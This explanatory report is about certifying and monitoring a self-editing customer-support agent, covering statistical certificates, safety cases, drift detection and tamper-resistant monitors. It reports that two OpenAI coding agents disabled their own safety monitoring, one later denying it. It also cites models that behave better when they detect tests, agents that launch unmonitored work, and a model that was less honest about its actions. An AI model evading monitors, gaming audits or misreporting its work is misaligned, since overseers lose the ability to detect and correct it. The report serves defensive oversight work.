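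- **Tests may lack a settled right answer.** Developers then argue by comparison, for example that the agent is no worse than the people who did the job before. Nobody formally certified those people either, so the shop may not know their error rate.
- **The owner may not control the model.** The shop can't freeze the version it argued for if it rents the model.

The live evidence is harder to interpret when an agent edits itself. Suppose staff check all 28,000 requests over four weeks and find no wrong refunds. For a frozen agent, this would put the rate of wrong refunds below about 1 in 9,000. If 40 versions shared those requests, that bound applies only to their average rate. A version with a rate of 1 in 250 would still have about a 6% chance of handling its 700 requests without a mistake. The result is therefore better evidence for the editing process than for any one version, and it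 bears on the next version only if the agent keeps making similar edits.

There is also no agreed rule for how often to revise a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes simple safety cases as already feasible, but leaves the question of when and how developers should update them after deployment to further research.

### A certificate with a failure rate and an expiry date

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a certificate that states its own limits. It covers one frozen configuration, identified by its digest, and claims that the failure rate on a declared mix of requests is below a threshold $\tau$. It also states the risk of wrongly certifying a bad system, $\alpha$, and the number of requests after which it expires. If monitoring raises an alarm, the digest no longer matches or the certificate expires, a stated fallback takes over, such as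 human staff.

To decide whether to certify, an auditor runs $n$ trials, counts $k$ failures, and calculates an upper limit on the true failure rate:

$$U(k,n)=\text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\alpha;\;k+1,\;n-k).$$

This is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability $\alpha$. The auditor certifies the system if $U\le\tau$.

With 400 trials, a threshold of 5% and $\alpha=0.025$, the system may fail at most 11 times. Eleven failures give an upper limit of about 4.9%, and 12 give 5.2%. The shop's agent failed 20 of its 400 tasks, which gives an upper limit of 7.6%, so it would not get this certificate even though its measured failure rate is exactly 5%. The shop could certify it at a threshold of 8%, a weaker claim that the data support.

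Any edit changes the digest and voids the certificate. deVadoss would also treat any edit as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act, a much stricter test than the Act's own. The shop's agent would therefore need a new certificate for every version, and repeated certification makes the error allowance important. deVadoss simulated 24 consecutive certifications in which 70% of the versions had a 2% failure rate and the rest had a 5% failure rate, the threshold at which a version counts as unacceptable.

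| How the auditor sets the allowance | Acceptable versions certified | Series with at least one false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Halve it for each new test | 21% | 1% |
| Use the same 5% every time | 94% | 23% |
| Earn more with each certificate issued | 92% | 34% |

Halving gives the strongest protection, but the auditor could certify almost nothing after the fifteenth test. The last method, alpha-investing, allows false certificates but keeps their expected number to about 5% of the expected total number of certificates. For 520 certified versions, that could mean 26 that shouldn't have passed. This guarantee applies to the process as a whole, and it may be acceptable if hard limits keep each bad version from doing much damage.

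deVadoss also addresses systems that behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose an agent fails 6% of real requests but cuts its failures by 60% whenever it detects an audit. If it always detects one, it has a 74% chance of passing the 400-trial test. The proposed remedy is a sealed audit. The auditor picks a random set of future requests and publishes an encrypted record of the choice, then reveals it after the agent has answered them. The agent can't tell which requests count, so its chance of passing falls to 0.2%. This would suit a self-editing agent, which might otherwise accumulate edits that help only on test-like tasks. However, the shop learns the result only after customers have received the answers, so a sealed audit can't replace the gate.

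A certificate for the average failure rate can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If gift-card customers made up 1% of requests and the agent failed 15% of those requests and 2% of the rest, the agent would pass the 400-trial audit 85% of the time. A separate guarantee for that group would take about 31,200 trials.

Withdrawing a certificate and handing the work to staff also has a cost. Suppose the agent deteriorates to an 8% failure rate and staff fail 1% of the time. Switching to staff prevents seven failures in 100 requests. If a failure costs $50, that saves $3.50 a request, so the switch loses money if staff cost $4 a request more than the agent. A self-editing agent can usually return to its last certified version instead, which is cheaper. All of deVadoss's experiments are simulations without language models, so they show how the rules behave when their assumptions hold.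 The rules might work less well in an audit of a real agent.

### What OpenAI's safety cases cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each new level of capability makes models harder to analyse than aircraft or power stations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company.

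*Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers the later stages as well. OpenAI divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, practical use by its own staff, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review of both itself and its safeguards to move to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

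A new scaffold can change both capabilities and access, so it is relevant to the reviews. But a review is due when a model advances a stage, and editing the scaffold doesn't advance the model. An agent already in use by staff could rewrite its tools many times without triggering a stage review.

OpenAI's duties under EU rules come closer to covering such edits. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk. Connecting an agent to a payment system might count as a new integration, but rewording a prompt almost certainly wouldn't. The reports also concern OpenAI's models, so if the shop builds its agent on one of them, the shop is responsible for the agent's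 safety case.

### Whether a process certificate certifies only paperwork

Critics of process certification object that assessors end up checking documents rather than the agent. The shop could produce a test report, a signed log entry and a rollback plan for each of its 520 edits while the agent got steadily worse in a way its tests didn't measure.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar worry about OpenAI's training guidelines, which include tests for misalignment, written dissents, approval by senior leaders, and the ability to pause or reverse a run. He thinks that carrying all of this out would be a great improvement, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A developer can follow every guideline and still miss a risk that none of them covers.

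Outside assessors don't automatically solve the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards, one of which, Transluce, gets access to safety-case documents. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

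The best reply to the objection is that an assessor can test the predictions that follow from a claim about a process. The assessor can submit harmful edits without warning, try to alter the gate, and order a surprise rollback. Reviews can also stop a release, as when OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to act without permission.

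An assessor can also test the versions that the process produced. Suppose the assessor picks 59 of the year's 520 versions at random and runs each on 1,000 fresh tasks, applying deVadoss's rule with a threshold of 10% failures. A version with a true success rate of 95% will almost certainly pass. If all 59 pass, the assessor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the year's versions had a true success rate below 90%. This takes 59,000 runs, compared with 520,000 for testing every version.

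Such a sample could still miss a few very bad versions, and it can't measure rare harms, so the limits in the payment service remain necessary. The old versions must also still run, so if the shop rents its model, the assessor should draw the sample every few weeks, before the provider retires the model those versions used.

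## What continuous monitoring would have to catch

Even with a good admission gate and hard limits in the payment service, some failures will appear only in live use. Monitoring means measuring the agent while it serves customers and acting on the results. When a result is bad, the shop can alert a person, freeze edits, roll back to an earlier version, or stop the agent and hand its requests to staff.

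Freezing edits causes little disruption because the agent can keep working while it is prevented from changing itself. The freeze stops the agent from building on a faulty version and keeps the list of suspect edits from growing.

### Eight failures and their signals

| Failure | Signal | Who holds the signal | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | Rising failure rate in audited live requests | Staff who audit | Alert, then freeze edits |
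| Interactions between edits | Worse results than the last fully tested version on the same tasks | Staff who run the gate | Freeze edits, roll back |
| Rare severe errors | An attempted refund that breaks a hard limit | Payment service | Stop refunds |
| Edits that act only in unusual conditions | New code runs on a live request for the first time | Host machine | Alert, hold the payment |
| Widened permissions | Use of an account, key or action that isn't on the approved list | The services that grant access | Block it, roll back |
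| Disabled logs or checks | A planted test alert doesn't arrive | A person outside the agent's systems | Stop |
| Changes that bypass the gate | The running version's digest has no approval on record | The program that starts the agent | Stop, restart the last approved version |
| A changed model or tool | Fixed test prompts or calls get different answers | A monitor with its own access to both | Freeze edits, re-test |

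Interactions need their own signal because a gate can approve every edit in a harmful series, as it did with the reminders in *HarnessX*.

Auditing a sample of requests is nearly useless for catching rare, severe errors. If the agent tries to pay the wrong person once in 10,000 requests, staff who audit 50 requests a day would see one such attempt about every 200 days. The payment service, which processes every refund, can block the payment and report the attempt. The shop can then turn off refunds and leave the agent answering questions. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists suspending a single feature as a possible response to an alarm, along with auditing, human review and switching to a fallback.

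Some edits have no effect for months. For example, a rule that the agent writes in July for handling returned Christmas gifts might not run until January. The host machine can record which lines of code run and raise an alert the first time that rule handles a real return. This doesn't work for prompts, because the model reads the whole prompt on every request, whether or not a given rule applies. The shop can instead create the unusual condition itself, for example by sending the agent to a test website that fails the identity check from Roesner and Kohno's experiment.

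An agent can also gain power without any new permission, for example if an edit makes it use a key for discount codes that it has always held but never used. Monitoring would then have to detect the first use of the key. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends human approval before an edit changes permissions, network access, credential handling, deployment or the rules for human review. That would catch an edit that adds a key, but probably not one that starts using a key the agent already has.

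A digest check at startup misses anything that changes while the agent is running, so the shop should repeat the check, perhaps every hour.

When a tool changes, freezing the agent's edits stops it from adapting to a fault that may be temporary. If the payment service starts reporting amounts in cents instead of dollars, the agent may learn to divide by 100. If the service then goes back to dollars, customers will receive a hundredth of what the shop owes them.

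### NIST's review of monitoring practice

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The review draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The two smaller workshops had 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 attendees. The review divides monitoring into six categories, which the examples here apply to the shop.

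| Category | What it measures | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refund decisions that are correct |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Response times and failed calls to the payment service |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of its dealings with people | Whether customers understand why the agent refused a refund |
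| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to trick the agent into paying |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | Whether customers learn they are talking to a machine |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether one group of customers gets worse treatment |

Workshop participants and papers described how hard it is to set baselines for drift and notice gradual decline. Correct answers for live requests are often late, expensive or unavailable. At the shop, for example, someone has to investigate a refund to know whether the agent should have granted it.

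One participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when it is closely linked to intervention, as it can be in a self-editing agent. If the agent repairs every failure the auditors find, the audited failure rate may fall while other failures continue. The shop can withhold half of the audit results from the agent and use them only for measurement. The withheld results show whether a repair works beyond the cases that prompted it, but they don't reveal kinds of failure that the auditors never look for.

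The review also found that logs are hard to combine when a system's parts run on different machines. One refund may leave records with the agent, the model provider and the payment service. A shared request number and the agent's digest would let the shop match its own records, but the shop may not be able to see the provider's.

The review leaves open how often to monitor. Participants asked whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to events, and what should prompt a re-evaluation. Rao and colleagues collected problems and opinions but did not test methods, so the review has no figure for how many requests the shop should audit, a question statistics can partly answer.

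### How long a small rise takes to detect

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and wrongly grants a refund in 1% of them, and an edit raises this to 2%. Staff who audit 50 random requests a day would then see an average of one such failure a day instead of one every two days, a difference they could not distinguish from chance on any single day.

Sequential change detection adds up the evidence from day to day. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a standard method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Each audited request gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at the new rate than at the old one:

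$$\ell(\text{failure})=\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01}=0.693,\qquad \ell(\text{success})=\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}=-0.01015.$$

The monitor keeps a running total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $b$:

$$W_n=\max(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell_n).$$

One failure adds as much as about 68 successes take away. At the old rate there are 99 successes per failure, so the total tends to fall back to zero. At the new rate there are 49, so it tends to rise. The average rise per request is

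$$D=0.02\times0.693+0.98\times(-0.01015)=0.00391.$$

With a threshold of $\ln 10{,}000=9.21$, the expected delay is approximately

$$\frac{b}{D}=\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.00391}\approx 2{,}350\text{ requests}.$$

At 50 audits a day, this takes about 47 days. By then the agent has made about 67 more edits and wrongly granted about 470 extra refunds.

The threshold guarantees an average of at least 10,000 audited requests, or 200 days, between false alarms, but at these failure rates the actual average is over 200 years. If the shop can accept a false alarm about every 200 days, it can lower the threshold to about 3.35, which reduces the average delay to about 13 days, or 19 edits.

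The calculation assumes that the shop knows what size of change to look for. At a failure rate of 1.44%, the average score is zero, and below that the total tends to fall even if the agent has become worse. With the higher threshold, a rise to 1.3% would go unnoticed for more than two years on average. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should stop reusing stored reasoning, questions an earlier proof that the delay in such cases is infinite. Two years is still too long for the shop, so it should run a second total tuned to smaller changes.

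The formula also treats requests as independent, but Xie points out that real interactions affect each other because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback. If customers tell their friends the agent is generous, failures will arrive in clusters, which could cause false alarms.

### Ways to shorten the delay

More auditing helps in direct proportion. The table uses the higher threshold and the same rise from 1% to 2%.

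| Monitoring | Requests a day | Average delay | Edits made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff audit a small sample | 50 | 47 days | 67 |
| Staff audit a larger sample | 200 | 12 days | 17 |
| A model judges every request, with errors | 1,000 | 7 days | 10 |
| Staff audit every request, without errors | 1,000 | 2.4 days | 3 |

The third row assumes that the judging model catches 90% of wrongly granted refunds and wrongly flags 2% of the other requests. Each judgement carries about a third as much information as a perfect audit, but there are 20 times as many judgements as audits in the small sample. Staff should still check some of the judgements, because an edit that changes how the agent explains its decisions could also change how often the judging model is wrong.

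Real monitors can perform far worse than the formula's limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) used the formula to calculate that a monitor would need at least about 1.3 tokens to detect that a language model had started making things up. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, and it missed more than two thirds of all cases at the chosen false-alarm rate. Most of the gap came from scores that captured only part of the available evidence.

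Auditing more heavily after each edit works better with a pinned release every four weeks than with an edit every 17 hours, which would require the shop to audit heavily all the time. If staff audit 500 requests a day for the first week after a release, they detect the rise in about five days on average. At two minutes per request, the extra audits take about 105 hours per release.

In a staged release, the shop can give the new version 10% of requests and leave the rest with the old one. If staff audit all 100 requests the new version handles each day, they need about 24 days to detect a rise in wrong refunds, but by then the new version has made only about 24 extra wrong refunds instead of 240. Running both versions side by side also helps separate the effect of the release from a seasonal change in requests. However, customers on the old version have to wait for the release's fixes.

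According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff with limited access to a long-running model saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

**Fixed test prompts.** Every night, the shop can run the agent on the same 400 tasks, all with known correct answers. This gives eight times as many results as the daily audit, and comparing each task's result with its earlier ones removes some of the noise. But the tasks cover only what the shop thought to include, and the agent may adapt to them if it sees the results.

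The fixed prompts that Akhtyamov recommends for detecting a silent change of model should bypass the scaffold. Edits to the scaffold then can't affect the answers, so a change in the answers suggests that the provider changed the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token and compares the probabilities that the model assigned to it. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for services that don't reveal these probabilities, and reports tests on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. These checks are cheap enough to run often, but they show only that the model has changed, so the shop still has to find out whether its agent has become worse.

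### Which version to compare with

A monitor compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline, but a self-editing agent is supposed to move away from its old behaviour. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned from each other, partly about facts that changed over time. An alarm with fixed limits went off repeatedly as the agents learned, while one that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps mostly stayed quiet.

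The researchers then made one agent start giving planted wrong answers, eventually 75% of the time. The moving alarm easily detected the change when it took 10 steps. When it took 800, the alarm's limits moved along with it and the alarm mostly did not go off, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor has to trade one problem against the other.

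The conflict is milder when answers are clearly right or wrong. Useful learning shouldn't make the agent grant more unjustified refunds, so the shop can keep a fixed limit on those. A baseline is harder to choose for the share of all refund requests the agent grants, because a rise from 60% to 70% could mean better decisions or more lenient ones. For measures like this, the shop can keep comparing the agent with the released version and let only a person change the baseline.

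### Monitors the agent can't edit

In October 2026, two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened its internal safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), each considered whether the monitoring should stay on, then treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. One suppressed alerts to people, and the other removed a monitor and later denied it. OpenAI didn't give either incident its highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped the runs.

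It is unclear why the agents disabled their monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence in finishing a task, but is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. In either case, the shop's defence is to prevent the agent from editing its monitors, because even an edit meant to remove clutter or save money can disable one.

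Protecting the monitor's code doesn't ensure that its alerts reach anyone. In the first incident, the monitor kept recording problems but nobody received the alerts. A lack of alerts could therefore mean either that nothing is wrong or that the alarm is broken. To tell which, the shop could have a separate program plant a fake violation every hour and check that the alert reaches a person. If it doesn't, the program should stop the agent.

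Monitoring also has to cover anything the agent starts. OpenAI found several cases in which a monitored agent launched other work that wasn't monitored. The company plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workloads that fall short. If the support agent sets up a nightly job to process returns, the host machine should block the job until someone has connected it to the monitors.

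Auditing and rollback procedures also belong outside the agent. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to these procedures can weaken oversight of every later change.

A monitor can also flag an action too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation, so the agent may have finished an action before the monitor flags it. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours so that an alarm within that time can still prevent the loss.

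### Agents that behave differently under test

Like deVadoss's sealed audit, live monitoring helps address the problem of agents that behave better when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models can tell tests from real use at rates well above chance. Given one transcript of each kind, the four open-source models it tested would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 80% of the time.

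Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, including some that involved controlling a simulated robot. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning suggested it suspected a test, it behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes, compared with 39% otherwise. But the more obviously dangerous tasks may have looked more like tests, which could explain some of the gap. In one episode, the model reasoned that the expected response to the test might be a refusal, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

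Developers can look for signs that a model recognises tests by comparing how often it mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes restricting safety claims when a model's behaviour may differ between testing and deployment.

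A self-editing agent could start to behave differently in tests than in live use without any intention to deceive. If every order number in the gate's tests starts with 999, an edit could work only for those orders and still pass. The shop should therefore compare the gate's results with audits of similar live requests. If the agent is 99% correct in the gate and 97% correct in live use, the gap could come from a different mix of requests or from edits that fit the tests too closely.

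### Finding the edit responsible

When the alarm sounds after 47 days, the shop has 67 edits to consider. Comparing the versions' failures won't help much, because staff audited only about 35 of each version's 700 requests. At a 2% failure rate, most versions would have no audited failures or just one.

The rise probably began around the last time the running total was at zero. The audits have collected about 47 wrongly granted refunds, roughly half of them due to the change. The shop can rerun the requests behind them on the version from before the rise and on the current one, and keep the 23 or so that only the current version gets wrong. It can then use those to run a binary search through the 67 edits, as it would with a faulty batch in a pinned release.

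This takes at most seven steps. If the shop runs each request three times per step to allow for chance, it needs about 480 runs. With fresh requests, it would need about 800 at each step to distinguish a 1% failure rate from 2%. Once the shop has found the edit, it can compare runs of the same request from before and after the change, which Shah and Kathrotia describe as a way to locate the faulty component.

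The search can give a misleading answer when edits interact. Suppose one edit saves parcel-tracking results for a day to reduce costs, and a later one grants a refund whenever tracking lists a parcel as lost. With both edits in place, the agent refunds parcels that turned up hours ago. The search would identify the later edit as the cause, although refreshing the tracking data might be the better repair. Testing every pair among 67 edits would require covering 2,211 combinations.

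If a failure depends on a note that an old version saved to memory and a later version reads, rerunning the code without that note won't reproduce the failure or reveal its cause. Chen and colleagues describe how harmless stored information can stay inactive across sessions and become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely or gives it more authority. The shop therefore needs a copy of the memory as it stood at each failure, as well as the code.

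Rolling back may not restore normal service either. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of robot upgrades, rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts when conditions had drifted after the upgrade, and task performance recovered only partly. The shop should rehearse rollbacks and have staff ready in case one fails. It should also add the 23 failing requests to its protected cases, so that the gate checks them when the agent resumes editing itself.
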